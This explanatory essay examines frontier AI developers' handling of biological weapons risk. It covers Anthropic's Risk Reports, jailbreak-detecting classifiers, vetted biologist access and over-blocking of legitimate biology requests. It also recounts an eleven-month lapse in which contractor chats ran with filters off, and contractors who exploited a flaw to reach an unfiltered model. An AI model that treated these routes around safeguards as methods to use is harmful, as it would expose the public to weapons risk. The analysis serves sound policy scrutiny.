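Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the change at first, mainly because Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

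The incentive to understate danger has probably shrunk, but it hasn't gone away, because a bad rating would still bring bad publicity. The ratings are also harder to dispute than the thresholds. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" risk from "low" or "medium". Two biologists can argue about whether a team would still need a world-leading specialist, but it is less clear what evidence would settle whether a risk is low or very low.

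Outsiders learn more from the reports than they did from a pass-or-fail decision, but the reports constrain the company less. Anthropic could have both informed outsiders and constrained itself. Williams and Freund suggest, for instance, that it could have required the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, which would have been a small burden.

### Filters, vetted users and stolen weights

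Once a developer has classified a model as dangerous, it tries to keep the dangerous help from most users. OpenAI trains its models to refuse explicit requests for help with weapons. On ambiguous subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, the models should explain general ideas but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's High tests measure troubleshooting, so this rule restricts the same ability that leads to the classification. Troubleshooting is also probably the help that a working virologist would want most.

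Users can sometimes get around a model's refusals, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic uses fast classifiers to block dangerous exchanges as they happen and more powerful ones to search for jailbreaks afterwards. It worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. OpenAI also has people review suspicious activity, and it can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

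Most people who are good at breaking safeguards can't judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards. OpenAI therefore pairs the two groups for its most sophisticated tests of these defences.

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose one biology request in a million is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests for every malicious one it catches. A developer can reduce that number by narrowing the filter, but it will then usually miss more of the dangerous requests.

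Vetted access is a way to avoid this trade-off. The developer checks who the users are and then relaxes the filters for them, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind-6. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. Much of the work then shifts from judging requests to judging people and institutions.

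None of these measures helps if someone steals the weights. OpenAI limits who can access them, restricts how data can leave its systems and watches for intrusions. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time. The new version was no longer meant to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to take the model. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the danger, which came mainly from wide access to an unguarded model. That reasoning is plausible, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard.

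Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security close to level 4 on RAND's scale for models at the CB-2 level. Williams and Freund describe level 4 as protection against theft by states. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach level 4 by itself.

### What the filters cost biologists

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a near-total block on biology requests. It expected the block to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter.

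Before the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that teach the classifier which subjects to block, asked outside and internal experts for comments, and produced new training examples. These changes cut diverted requests by 85%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the requests still diverted are harmless. Anthropic says it deliberately keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very likely benign. The figure also doesn't show whether the new filter misses dangerous requests more often than the old one. Anthropic says it checked that the filter still "generally" triggers on them but gives no rate.

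The benefits went mainly to doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Professional biologists gained much less, although they have the most use for a model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Vetted access seems more promising for them than a better filter, because a request to design a molecule may look the same whether the user wants a drug or a poison.

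### Eleven months without filters

While Anthropic was blocking legitimate biologists, it discovered that some of its other users had no biology filters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, spends more than 60 pages on the danger that its models might act against the company's wishes. But the most serious disclosure concerned weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

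Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The blocking classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched them off. It also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody received a warning.

About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies hired and vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of those companies could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers described in CB-1. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models' safeguards.

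Large numbers of people had access to a model without safeguards, which Anthropic had described as the main danger when it relaxed its security standard. It had focused on jailbreaks by the public and overlooked its own contractors.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

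That is probably right, but the check was weakest where an attacker was most likely to hide. Anthropic says that a job testing safeguards would have suited an attacker, yet its staff read only 30 of the 378 conversations from such tests. If 35 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all. A company of Anthropic's size could easily have read the other 348.

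A second failure affected the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain any weights.

Both incidents happened because Anthropic failed to apply the protections to some of its models' users, not because it misjudged what the models could do. It had put the models in the right category. In its February report, Anthropic listed access controls among its safeguards against weapons but did not consider the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk. It now rates the risk in February as "low" rather than "very low". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses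 IA* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about Risk Reports. A pass-or-fail decision about Opus 4 would have had no obvious place for this correction. Anthropic published it with a warning that similar failures it doesn't know about are now more likely. But the higher rating didn't automatically require the company to do anything.

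### When a rival's model is just as dangerous

A developer can also decide that its model needs less protection because attackers already have something as good. Safety researchers call the danger that one model adds, given all the others, its marginal risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both let themselves consider marginal risk, and Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic has broadened its own allowance for it. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. From 2024, it allowed itself to do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

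Under the current policy, marginal risk can play a major part in a decision to go ahead only if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors', and what it has done to alert the public and push for regulation. Anthropic rates that risk itself, so the lack of clear definitions matters here too.

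These clauses can fail when every developer uses them. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with any one of three equally capable, unprotected models. If one developer adds protections, the attacker can use another model and still have a 5% chance. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although together they have raised the attacker's chance by four percentage points. The first two developers to add protections would bear the full expense without reducing the risk, because the chance would return to 1% only once the third added them too.

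This supports Anthropic's claim that it can't solve the problem alone. It also supports the objection that the clauses let standards slip, because each weakly protected model gives the next company an excuse. OpenAI tries to prevent this by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promises that if it builds a model that could automate AI research and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if all competitors with such models have strong ones. Neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only in biology.

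Developers can loosen their standards for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he objects that the original idea was to agree on the response in advance, when nobody was hurrying to release anything. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded CB-2, replacing "significantly help" with "functionally substitute". The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks its models may meet the old description but not the new one.

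### Who checks the decision

Outsiders can check a decision only if they know how the developer reached it. In August 2025, after consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a developer should report what each test measures, how it ran the test and how the results affected its conclusions. The standard comes with a three-page template.

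OpenAI's account of Astra covers the first two points well, giving the number of questions in each High test, the human scores for comparison and the threshold. It covers the third in much less detail. OpenAI gives no rule for how many of the four tests a model must pass to count as High, and it mentions red teaming and earlier laboratory studies without explaining how much weight they had. STREAM is less useful for Anthropic's decisions about CB-2, because its first version focuses on benchmarks and Anthropic relies mainly on exercises with experts.

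Even with better reporting, the developer still judges its own models. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time, but did not for the August report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated research, and expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public version that METR's updated review had anticipated. The weapons sections could also benefit from outside review. Anthropic commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures, but this doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

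Companies now also face some legal pressure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice both cover help with chemical and biological weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | CBRN risks in general |
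| Safety framework | Published, and the company must follow it | Sent to the EU's AI Office |
| For each new model | A public summary of the risk assessment | A detailed report to the AI Office |
| Outside testing | The company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Usually required, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

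(The SB 53 column describes the duties of large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.)

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a biology test score at which a model is too dangerous to release. Under the EU code, developers define risk levels in advance and decide which ones they will accept. SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes the framework's promises more reliable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers radiological, nuclear and offensive cyber threats. The thresholds in its main policy omit all three.

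SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Anthropic's eleven months without filters probably wouldn't count as one, because the law's definition mostly requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The public learned of the lapse in filtering from a Risk Report that Anthropic had voluntarily promised to publish. In its June proposal for federal rules, Anthropic recommends requiring developers to publish such a report at least every six months.
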